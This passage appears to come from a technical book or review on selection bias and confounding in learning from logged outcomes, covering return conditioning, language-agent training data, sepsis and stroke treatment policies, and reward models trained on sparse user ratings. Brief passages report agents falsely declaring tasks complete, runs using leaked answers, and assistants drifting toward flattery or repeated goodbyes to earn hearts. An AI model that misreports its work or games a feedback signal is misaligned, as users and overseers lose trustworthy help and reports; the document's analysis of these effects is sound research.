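Experiments had shown the danger of luck before Russo's proof. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studied return conditioning, which the Decision Transformer model had made popular. The model learns to predict a player's next action from the current situation and the total reward the player went on to earn. A developer then specifies a high reward and takes the action the model predicts. Training keeps all the runs, but specifying a reward has much the same effect as imitating only the runs that earned it.

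Their simplest test is a gambling task with three actions, which the player in the training data chose equally often. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The other gamble never earns exactly 1. So two thirds of the runs that earned 1 took the safe action, and one third took the first gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions, so it averages (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or −0.17. More data of the same kind can't raise this average, because the proportions are already exact.

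The reward is a collider here:

gambled → earned 1 ← good luck

Everyone who gambled and earned 1 had good luck, so in those runs gambling looks safe.

This result is consistent with Russo's. If success means earning exactly 1, return conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 83%, as the theorem implies. But the average reward is still far below the 1 that the safe action guarantees, because earning exactly 1 is only a proxy for earning a good average.

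Paster and colleagues prove when this kind of imitation can reliably reach a goal, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. It can do so if and only if, at every point in a run, learning that the run eventually met the goal would not change the odds of the environment's next response, given everything that has happened so far. A goal defined by the player's choice of action meets this condition, but total reward usually doesn't, because knowing that a gambler finished ahead reveals that the gamble paid off.

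Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the reward that each run earned with the average reward of similar runs. It works in three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. ESPER trains it so that a run's cluster helps to predict the player's actions but does not help a second network predict how the environment responds.
2. ESPER calculates the average reward in each cluster.
3. It trains a policy to predict actions from the situation and that average.

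In the gambling task, runs that took the same gamble can share a cluster whether they won or lost. The first gamble then has a value of −2.5 and the safe action a value of 1, so a model asked for a value of 1 chooses the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the right-hand column 20% of the time, and some of the training data came from a player who always played there. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the player scored 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is an established offline reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action.

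| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the gap between return conditioning and ESPER in Connect Four is uncertain. Paster and colleagues score return conditioning at 0.80 in their results table, but in their discussion they say it can reach at most 0.2, which is equivalent to winning 60% of games. Both figures are well below ESPER's. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve return conditioning, whereas ESPER came closer to its target scores. Earlier tests had mostly used tasks with little or no randomness, which hid the weakness.

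ESPER depends on the losing runs. If a log contained only runs that earned 1, the gamble and the safe action would have the same average return, and no clustering of the records could separate them. CQL would have the same problem. Both methods correct for luck when the developer has all the runs, but not when someone has already removed the failures.

### Language agents trained with and without their failures

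Success conditioning would drop all failed runs from the training data of language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Bin and colleagues warn that this can remove steps, such as a wrong guess about a fault or the decision to undo a change, from which an agent would learn to diagnose problems and recover from them.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one of the most direct tests in *Terminal-World*. They had a large model attempt 5,723 command-line tasks, and about 40% of its runs passed the automatic check. They then trained smaller models on different selections of these runs and tested them on the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks solved.

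| Training data | Runs | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 14 (15.7%) | 19 (21.3%) |
| Reduced set, without dropping failures | 2,300 | 11 (12.4%) | 16 (18.0%) |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 9 (10.1%) | 14 (15.7%) |
| All runs, with failures as examples to avoid | 5,700 | 8 (9.0%) | 13 (14.6%) |

Each model completed five fewer tasks when the failures were dropped. Most of that difference could be due to having less data, so the fairer comparison is between the two sets of 2,300 runs. There the difference is only two tasks for each model, which could easily be chance.

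If the difference is real, Cheng and colleagues suggest it arises because failed runs contain more error correction and cover harder tasks. Task difficulty introduces a selection effect that Russo's theorem leaves out. The theorem compares actions within a single situation, so the number of records from each situation doesn't matter. But a real model learns from a limited number of examples, and keeping only successes leaves mostly easy tasks, just as the delivery firm's punctuality filter left few hard rounds.

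The labels may also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 300 runs that had failed the automatic check and asked four AI models to judge whether each had completed its task. By majority vote, the models judged that 67.7% had. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most steps in these runs were correct and that the failures came from a few critical steps. This would explain why treating whole failed runs as examples to avoid did so badly.

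However, the judges may have been too lenient. They read the task and a record of the run, while the check inspected the files and programs the agent left behind. Cheng and colleagues found elsewhere that their own trained agent sometimes declared a task complete after breaking one of the task's rules. A judge could accept a similar mistaken claim, and the researchers do not report any human review of these 300 verdicts. The figure shows that the two definitions of success give different results for most of the failures, but it does not establish which definition is right.

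Other studies favour dropping failures. *LEAF* (2026) trained robot-control models on successes alone or on successes and failures together, with each run labelled by its outcome. It then asked the second group for success, much as Paster and colleagues asked for a high reward. The amount of training was held equal, so every failed run took the place of a successful one. The models that had seen failures mostly did worse, but few attempts succeeded in either group, so this evidence is noisy too.

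Liu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, tested an agent that, without any training, writes notes on its past runs and reads the relevant ones before a new task. On 812 web-browsing tasks, it succeeded 31.4% of the time with notes from all its runs and 33.5% with notes from successes only, a difference of about 17 tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that failed runs contain misleading sequences of actions. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that inserting failed actions and error messages into an agent's history reduced its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. Both studies show that errors can distract an agent that reads them while it works, but this isn't evidence that training on errors is harmful.

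Some developers select runs by how the agent behaved instead of how the run ended. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares the two methods and reports an overall score of 30.66 for an agent trained on runs selected by behaviour and 26.13 for one trained on runs selected by outcome. The outcome-trained agent improved in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for the behaviour-trained agent. However, it never completed a successful run in two settings, while the behaviour-trained agent completed at least one in all 12.

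Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, hid the outcome from the model that reviewed their training runs. The reviewer looked for runs in which the agent used evidence from its surroundings and made real progress, and rejected those that relied on leaked answers or broke the rules. The researchers kept 2,852 of 3,070 runs. The model that produced the runs had passed half of a sample of 100 tasks, so if that rate holds overall, close to half of the kept runs were failures. Training on them raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. The researchers did not report results from training on successes alone, so it is unclear whether keeping failures contributed to the gain.

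A compromise is to keep mistakes that the agent later corrected. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a training set for data-analysis agents that includes a small share of runs that contain errors but reach an acceptable answer. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) created recoveries on purpose. They let a model fail, saved the state of the computer, and had a stronger model take over from there. The first model then learned from the stronger model's repairs, without imitating its own errors. After this and a round of reinforcement learning, it solved 34.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 20.2%. The stronger model's help and the extra training could account for some of that gain.

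These methods put examples of recovery back into the data, but they still filter for success. Xie and colleagues kept a demonstration only if the repaired work passed the automatic check. An agent trained on such data sees many errors but none that proved impossible to fix, so the demonstrations can't show it when to give up or ask for help. Xie and colleagues do use failed repairs in their reinforcement learning stage, which compares several attempts from the same starting point.

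AI models produced the runs in these studies of language agents, so the results are relevant to whether an AI system should learn from failures, either its own or another model's. The studies do not test what happens when developers filter records of human behaviour.

### People who know more than the record

Russo's guarantee assumes that a person's choice depends only on the recorded situation and chance. Human logs can violate this assumption. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually avoided this problem by generating their own data in simulators.

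Suppose a different shortcut floods on half of all days. Drivers hear about floods on the radio, but the log records only the road they took and whether they arrived on time. On clear days they all take the shortcut and arrive on time. On flooded days they all take the main road and 60% arrive on time, while anyone who took the shortcut would be late.

| Over 1,000 trips | Trips using the shortcut | On time |
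|---|---|---|
| Drivers who hear the radio | 500 | 800 |
| System that copies all trips | 500 | 550 |
| System that copies only punctual trips | 625 | 538 |
| What the theorem would predict for that system | 625 | 850 |

In the log, every trip by the shortcut arrives on time, compared with 60% of trips by the main road. Success conditioning therefore raises the shortcut's share of trips from 50% to 62.5%, and the action-influence calculated from the log implies that on-time trips will rise from 800 to 850. But the system has no radio, so it takes the shortcut on flooded days as often as on clear ones. Half of its shortcut trips are late, and only 538 trips arrive on time.

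Most of this loss comes from copying people without knowing what they knew, since a system that copies every trip also falls to 550. Copying only the successful trips makes the result slightly worse. Without a radio, the best policy is always to take the main road, but success conditioning makes the system take it less often. The warning sign that Russo identified also fails here, because the policy changes enough to seem reassuring but in the wrong direction.

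Combining records from different people can cause a similar problem. A skilled driver may overtake safely where a novice would crash, and if the log does not record who was driving, overtaking will look safer than it is for a novice. Russo points out that when the data come from several policies, the recorded situation may have to include everything that happened earlier in the run. Earlier manoeuvres might show how skilled a driver is, but the history of these trips would not reveal a flood warning that only the driver had heard.

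This is less of a problem for runs by language agents, because a developer can save everything the model read before it acted. Even so, developers sometimes hide part of that record from the model they are training. Cheng and colleagues gave the large model step-by-step guidance, which raised its success rate from 27.6% to 39.6% in a test on 500 tasks, and then removed the guidance before training the smaller models. Removing it seemed to help, since models trained with the guidance left in solved two fewer benchmark tasks at each size. The guidance described how to do a task, which a model could learn from the steps themselves, whereas the delivery system could not learn from practice which days are flooded.

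Recording the flood warnings would solve the problem, provided the system could also receive them. Otherwise, the developer could let the system make its own trips and learn from those. It would be on time for 50% of trips by the shortcut and 60% by the main road. Because the system has no hidden information, the guarantee would apply again, but the first round would raise its success rate only from 53.8% to 54.2%. A delivery firm might accept the late parcels this would cause. Doctors also act on things they never write down, but a hospital can seldom experiment so freely with treatments.

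## Observation: treatment policies learned from hospital records

Researchers who want a learning system to choose medical treatments usually train it on records of past care. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. It used offline reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ damage.

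Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too little treatment can lead to organ failure, while too much can cause fluid to build up in the lungs. The AI Clinician recommended how much fluid and vasopressor to give in each four-hour period, and Komorowski and colleagues estimated that following it would improve survival. Many later studies copied its design.

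### From a chart to a policy

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, used a similar design. From MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, they took 21,189 stays by patients with sepsis and cut each stay into four-hour steps. They then turned each step into three things:

1. A state, which describes the patient's condition. A program sorted the measurements and the previous 12 hours of treatment into 200 clusters of similar cases.
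2. An action, which combines one of five levels of fluid with one of six levels of vasopressor. This makes 30 possible actions.
3. A reward, which is +1 if the patient leaves hospital alive, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every other step.

The program estimates the value of each action in each state, working back from the final reward:

value of action = expected reward now + expected value of the best action in the next state

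The learned policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, which should be the one that gives the patient the best chance of survival. By these estimates, 69.9% of the doctors' choices were significantly worse than the policy's. Either the doctors were usually wrong or the data produced misleading estimates.

A treatment policy learned from hospital records could be wrong because a filter removed some patients, because doctors gave more treatment to sicker patients, or because the data show events in the wrong order.

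### Patients missing from the sepsis records

Liu and colleagues kept adults who met the definition of sepsis at least once during their stay. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) started each patient's data up to 28 hours before sepsis began. Both datasets can therefore include doctors' decisions from before a patient had sepsis, but only for patients who later developed it.

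Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with an infection and doctors treat half of them early. Sepsis develops in 50 of the treated patients and 150 of the others. It kills 30% of the septic patients in each group, and nobody else dies. Early treatment has cut deaths from 45 to 15. But a database of septic patients shows 30% dying in both groups, so early treatment looks useless. If the infections that progress despite treatment are also the most dangerous, it will look harmful. Developing sepsis is a collider:

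early treatment → developed sepsis ← dangerous infection

The definition of sepsis also excludes some patients. Liu and colleagues identified suspected infections from doctors' orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, so patients whose infections nobody suspected are missing. Sun and Tang also dropped any series too short to fill one time step. Because they compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, they excluded anyone with less than eight hours of data, including patients who died that quickly.

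Neither study was designed to measure how these rules change the learned policy. In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence of a filter in intensive-care data, although they estimated the effect of one treatment instead of learning a policy. They used target trial emulation on about 18,000 patients with sepsis to test whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to ordinary fluids reduced deaths within 28 days. Randomised trials, taken together, had found no clear effect, with an odds ratio for death of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.80–1.08).

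When Doutreligne and colleagues counted only albumin given in the first 24 hours, their preferred method also found roughly no effect. When they extended the window to 72 hours, immortal time bias made albumin look much better. Developers train sepsis treatment policies on the same kind of records.

Doutreligne and colleagues also warn against using billing codes to find patients with sepsis. Albumin is expensive, so a hospital may be more likely to record a sepsis code for patients who receive it. Patients on ordinary fluids may get the code only if they are severely ill. Selecting patients by code would compare a broad group on albumin with the sickest of the others. The researchers avoided this by using a clinical definition of sepsis. However, they required at least 24 hours of follow-up, so their result does not cover patients who died on the first day.

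### Sicker patients get more treatment

Even a database with no missing patients can mislead a program through confounding. Doctors had given albumin to sicker people. Of the patients who received it, 80% were on vasopressors, compared with 42% of those on ordinary fluids alone.

Liu and colleagues found that this made learned policies too cautious about treatment when a single state contained patients who were not equally ill. Suppose a state includes 100 patients in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and 100 more stable patients. A high dose helps both groups:

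| | Survived on a high dose | Survived on a low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Stable | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Both together | 67 of 100 (67%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

A program that cannot tell the groups apart sees only the bottom row and recommends a low dose for everyone.

To reduce this bias, Liu and colleagues formed new states using canonical correlation analysis, which gives more weight to measurements closely related to treatment, diagnosis and survival. Within the new states, patients with and without shock had received more similar doses of vasopressor than in the old ones, which suggests that the new states captured more of what the doctors had considered. For patients in shock, the resulting policy chose the largest volumes of fluid more often than doctors did, but it still chose the highest vasopressor doses less often.

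Some confounding probably remained. Even with the improved states, the estimated value of the doctors' treatment did not differ significantly from the value of giving no vasopressors and almost no fluid. It is hard to believe that these treatments do nothing for patients with sepsis, so the doctors probably knew things about their patients that the states left out.

### Testing a policy without treating anyone

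Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data collected under a different one. One method, importance sampling, applies inverse probability weighting to a whole series of decisions. Each patient's record gets a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action / doctors' probability of it)

The estimate is a weighted average of patients' outcomes, with more weight on patients whose doctors treated them as the new policy would have.

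The method has too few usable patient records when treatment involves many steps. Sun and Tang's data cover up to 80 hours per patient, or 20 four-hour steps. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, only about one record in a million will match the policy at all 20 steps. To avoid relying on perfect matches, Sun and Tang tested a mixture of the new policy (90%) and the doctors' estimated behaviour (10%), and capped the largest weights. This makes the estimate more stable, but the policy they tested is not exactly the one they trained.

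Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to predict the total future reward if the new policy makes all the later decisions. It can use records that match the policy for only part of a stay. But it still depends on accurate records of states and rewards, and a few bad records can change the estimate a lot. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020), Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues calculated how much the estimate would change if they removed steps one at a time. Their test data came from 346 records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

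Six steps had an unusual influence on the estimate. One contained a single low blood-pressure reading that doctors had not treated, and removing that step would have changed the estimate by 29%. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip. In another, a patient deteriorated but treatment appeared to begin only in the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After Gottesman and colleagues corrected the two records, neither step had an unusual influence.

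Correcting individual records cannot help if the database has merged patients who need different treatment. Suppose it combines equal numbers of two types of patient, A and B, without recording which is which. Doctors treat half of each type at random, and half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. A new policy would treat only type A. If type A patients survive only with treatment and type B patients survive only without it, everyone survives under the new policy. If the effects are reversed, everyone dies. The merged database looks the same in both cases, however many patients it contains.

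Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove when merging is safe. For each action, the new policy's probability divided by the doctors' probability must be the same for all the merged patients. This example fails because the ratio for treatment is 2 for type A and 0 for type B. The shock example also fails. A policy of always giving the high dose has a ratio of 1.25 for patients in shock, 80% of whom got that dose, and 5 for stable patients, 20% of whom did.

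### Later events in an earlier state

Grouping data into time steps can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:30, and the pressure recovers by 10:30. If an analyst uses the average pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 as the patient's state and the dose in the same period as the action, the state includes the result of the action. Epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers call this look-ahead bias.

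Suppose 200 patients all have low blood pressure and doctors give half of them a drug. Of those who get it, 80 recover normal pressure and live, compared with 40 of the others. Everyone else dies. An analyst who records each patient's pressure at the end of the step, after the drug has acted, gets this table:

| Recorded pressure | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 patients, all lived | 40 patients, all lived |
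| Low | 20 patients, all died | 60 patients, all died |

Within each row, the drug makes no difference. A program might therefore learn never to give it, which would reduce survival from 60% under the doctors to 40%.

Test data with the same fault would not reveal the mistake. They would show 120 patients with normal pressure, all of whom lived, and 80 with low pressure, all of whom died, with or without the drug. An evaluator would predict that 60% of patients survive under the new policy, the same as under the doctors, and would also predict 60% for a policy of always giving the drug, when the true figure is 80%. A doctor choosing a treatment cannot know what the patient's pressure will be after it.

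This error resembles immortal time because in both cases an analyst uses a later event to classify an earlier moment. Here, though, all 200 patients remain in the data and in the right treatment groups, but their condition is described incorrectly. Choosing a correct time zero for each patient would not be enough to fix this, because events must be in the right order at every step.

Sun and Tang avoid look-ahead bias by taking the state from data up to the end of one step and the action from the next. For the patient whose pressure fell at 9:00, the state would then come from before 8:00, when the pressure was still normal, but the fall and the dose it prompted would both lie in the following step. A doctor would appear to have given a vasopressor to a patient with normal pressure, whose pressure then fell.

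Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined records of intensive-care patients on continuous insulin and paired each change in dose with the blood-sugar reading before it. Grouping the data into time steps reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the pairs, and longer steps reversed more of them. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

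Grouping records into fixed time steps is common. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps, and one of those also used one-hour steps. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had converted their data to regular intervals. These studies were exposed to timing errors, but the counts don't show how many reached a wrong conclusion.

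### A simulated trial of regular time steps

To find out whether grouping harms the policies themselves, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that American regulators accept in place of some animal studies and modified it so that the time between treatment decisions varied at random. A policy trained in the simulator stood in for a competent doctor and produced the original records.

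Frost and colleagues then made several versions of these records. One kept the original timing, another added a decision every ten minutes, and two others grouped the data into two-hour or four-hour steps. They trained three algorithms on each version. One copied the simulated doctor, and the other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, were meant to improve on the doctor. They then used each trained policy to treat the virtual patients.

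With the original timing, both algorithms designed to improve on the doctor did so. With four-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than the same kind of model trained on the original records. Performance fell less with two-hour steps, and less still with ten-minute decisions.

Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on the grouped data it predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies actually achieved. Frost and colleagues think the policies had learned to exploit patterns created by the grouping, and that the evaluation treated the same patterns as real.

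The ten-minute version shows that an accurate evaluation does not guarantee a good policy. Its predictions were also fairly accurate, but most of the policies trained on it failed to beat the doctor. Frost and colleagues suggest that a model trained on frequent decisions learns to choose doses as if they could be corrected within minutes, which can be dangerous if the next decision is two hours away.

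This is good evidence that timing alone can cause harm, because the versions came from the same simulated treatment and differed only in how the researchers processed the data. The size of the loss may be different in hospitals, because the simulator chose the time between decisions at random, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating. The virtual patients were also simpler to describe than real ones, so each piece of information that grouping removed may have mattered more.

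Sun and Tang's comparison on real sepsis records gives some support for shorter time steps. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the researchers used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour, but the pattern changed when they trained that model together with the policy. They judged all the policies by importance sampling on grouped records, so they could not check whether the apparent gains would hold in practice. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three tested a policy prospectively in people, and two more used a simulator.

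### A reward that measured how ill patients already were

Three prominent studies, including the AI Clinician, had reported that learned policies did 10 to 32% better than doctors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested whether such a gain would hold up in stroke care, using a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used the 44,894 patients admitted from 2018 onwards, after new guidelines had standardised treatment.

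The policies chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, twice: soon after the stroke and when the patient left hospital. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee designed 14 versions of the reward and tested five families of algorithm, though not in every combination. When all five families were compared on one reward, there was no evidence that any did better than the doctors.

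Further tests of the main algorithm, conservative Q-learning, did show an apparent gain, which was statistically significant under fitted Q-evaluation with two versions of the reward. The standard version penalised disability and death, and the second added a penalty if a patient deteriorated within 72 hours.

These rewards mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. A model with no information about treatment could explain 70% of the variation in disability at three months. Suppose the model predicts a disability score of 5 for a severely ill patient and 1 for a mildly ill patient, and their actual scores are 4 and 1. Ignoring the bonuses and penalties, a reward of minus disability divided by 6 gives the first patient −0.67 and the second −0.17, even though the first did better than expected. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual score before calculating the reward gives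 them +0.17 and 0.

The table shows the estimated gain over doctors before and after this adjustment. On this scale, the smallest difference in disability that matters to patients is 0.167.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Three-month disability adjusted | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
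| Disability and early deterioration adjusted | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year disability, unadjusted | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year disability, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

After adjustment, none of the gains was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest unadjusted gain was 8% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

A patient's condition on arrival is the same whichever policy follows, so in an exact evaluation, subtracting a prediction based on it should lower both policies' scores equally and leave the estimated gain unchanged. The estimated gain did change, which suggests that an effect of severity was counted as an effect of treatment during learning or evaluation. The one-year comparison is a cleaner test of this than the three-month comparison, in which the adjusted reward also dropped the standard reward's extra penalty for death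 and its bonus for a good recovery. At one year, both final rewards used the same disability scale and differed only in whether Rhee subtracted the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome.

Rhee also adjusted the two parts of the second reward separately. Adjusting only the disability score lowered the estimated gain from 0.0101 to −0.0065, and also adjusting the penalty for early deterioration raised it to 0.0025. Rhee therefore attributes 218.6% of the overall fall to severity in the final reward. That figure is less precise than it looks, because the rise from −0.0065 to 0.0025 was not statistically significant.

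The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, had not revealed the problem. It estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the reward with the early penalty it was 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could do so. But severity, which was recorded, was distorting the estimate through the reward.

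Other ways of judging a policy also had problems on the registry data. Importance sampling reduced every 1,000 patients to an effective sample of about two. In about 450 training runs, the algorithms' own estimates of their policies' value were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee speculates that the earlier claims of 10 to 32% might shrink by a similar factor. However, Rhee's checklist records that those studies used importance sampling or matching, so the ratio does not show how far they were wrong.

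The overall null result may not apply to other treatments. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already received the recommended type of drug, which left little room for improvement. The adjustment may also have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, but correcting for that would raise the three-month gain only from 0.0033 to about 0.0045. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning suggested that treatment choices mattered 4.6 times as much for severe strokes as for mild ones. Rhee presents this as a reason to run a trial in patients with severe strokes, not as evidence that a policy would help them.

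The stroke results are evidence about confounding, but they also involve selection. The main analysis excluded the about 10% of patients who had no disability score at three months. If severe disability kept people from follow-up, and some treatments made follow-up more likely, having a score would be a collider. Adjusting the reward cannot correct for this, because patients with no recorded outcome have no reward to adjust.

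## Observation: preferences learned from the users who leave feedback

In the logs of an AI assistant, the outcome is usually the user's opinion of an answer, which is missing far more often than the disability scores in the stroke registry. In three products with published figures, users clicked a given kind of rating on fewer than 2% of answers. Developers use such ratings to train assistants and to decide whether a new version is better.

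### From ratings to a reward model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes its three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version.

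The standard formula for the second stage, the Bradley–Terry model, closely resembles the one for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the score. A person has a 50% chance of preferring A when the scores are equal, and a 73% chance when A's score is one point higher. If users rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the score can instead be the log-odds of approval.

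Selection begins before anyone leaves a rating, because people can rate only the answers an assistant gives. If the assistant is rarely frank, the log will contain few ratings of frank answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the data come from a mix of paid work and consumer use, and lists who supplies them as an open question.

Developers can then filter the feedback further by discarding ties and disagreements. Suppose 80 of 100 raters see no difference between two answers, 15 prefer A and 5 prefer B. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the votes. Or suppose raters choose one style over another 60% of the time, and three raters judge each pair. If the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, the favoured style wins 77% of the remaining pairs, and its lead in score triples from 0.41 to 1.22. Measurements of how much this filtering distorts real reward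 models are hard to find.

### Equal help, unequal clicks

Suppose an assistant gives 500 flattering answers and 500 frank ones, and 60% of each help the user. Among users who got help, 10% click approval after a flattering answer and 4% after a frank one. Among users who got no help, 2% click disapproval after either kind of answer.

| | Flattering | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
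| Answers that helped | 300 | 300 |
| Approvals | 30 | 12 |
| Disapprovals | 4 | 4 |
| No rating | 466 | 484 |
| Approval among rated answers | 88% | 75% |

The two styles are equally helpful, but a reward model trained on these ratings would score flattery 0.92 higher. That is the log of 2.5, the ratio of the two approval rates among users who got help.

Counting silence as disapproval does not fix this, because flattery would still have a higher approval rate, 6% against 2.4%. Weighting by each style's overall response rate does not fix it either. Every rating of a frank answer would count for more, whether it was an approval or a disapproval, so the approval figures would stay at 88% and 75%. Inverse probability weighting works only if the weights also depend on whether the answer helped. Each approval of flattery then counts as 10, each approval of frankness as 25 and each disapproval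 as 50, which restores 60% for both styles. But the log does not record how many silent users got help.

If the developer trains the assistant to flatter every time, 1,000 answers will get 60 approvals instead of 42. A trial that counted approvals would show a large improvement, although the assistant still helps 600 people.

### Who clicks, and who has left

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated 0.6% of conversation turns, and 2% of conversations contained any rating. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of reports from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI.

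Users who give no feedback may still be satisfied. Haddad and colleagues also recorded whether users clicked through to a paper cited in a report. For the tool that writes literature summaries, users did so for 5.5% of the reports that an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% of those it rated low quality. A developer who treated a missing click as a failure would count about 94% of the reports rated high quality as failures.

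The kind of feedback also affects which opinions are recorded. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, and found about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages often contained negative feedback but seldom praise. A reward model trained on follow-up messages would therefore learn mostly from complaints, unlike one trained on heart reactions, which would learn mostly from pleasant moments.

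In a third of the conversations in the Google study, the developer wrote only once, so follow-up messages miss these too. Some of those developers had what they needed and others had given up, and the log looks the same in both cases.

Users who stop using a product also stop rating it. If half of those who dislike flattery leave each month and everyone else stays, an even split of opinion becomes 80% in favour among the remaining users after two months, although nobody has changed their mind. Some evidence suggests that departures depend on satisfaction. Developers in the Google study who later stopped using the assistant had written more negative messages, but the correlation was weak (0.15). The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, a threshold set near the median, so it left out many who had tried the assistant briefly and abandoned it. Among first-time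 users of Asta, those who took no action on the page were the least likely to return.

These studies show that few users rate answers and that users who leave differ somewhat from those who stay. But they don't show how raters' opinions differ from those of silent users who saw the same answers, and few studies have measured this directly.

### Hearts at the end of a conversation

The clearest example of selective feedback affecting a deployed assistant comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about recommendations, personal writing or emotional connection with the AI, and often when saying goodbye.

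Han and colleagues used a million examples, labelling each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. That step is fairly harmless, as it is in case-control studies. The zeros are a bigger problem because they include both messages that users disliked and messages that they liked but did not react to.

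They then gave the heart score different weights in training, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the resulting versions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

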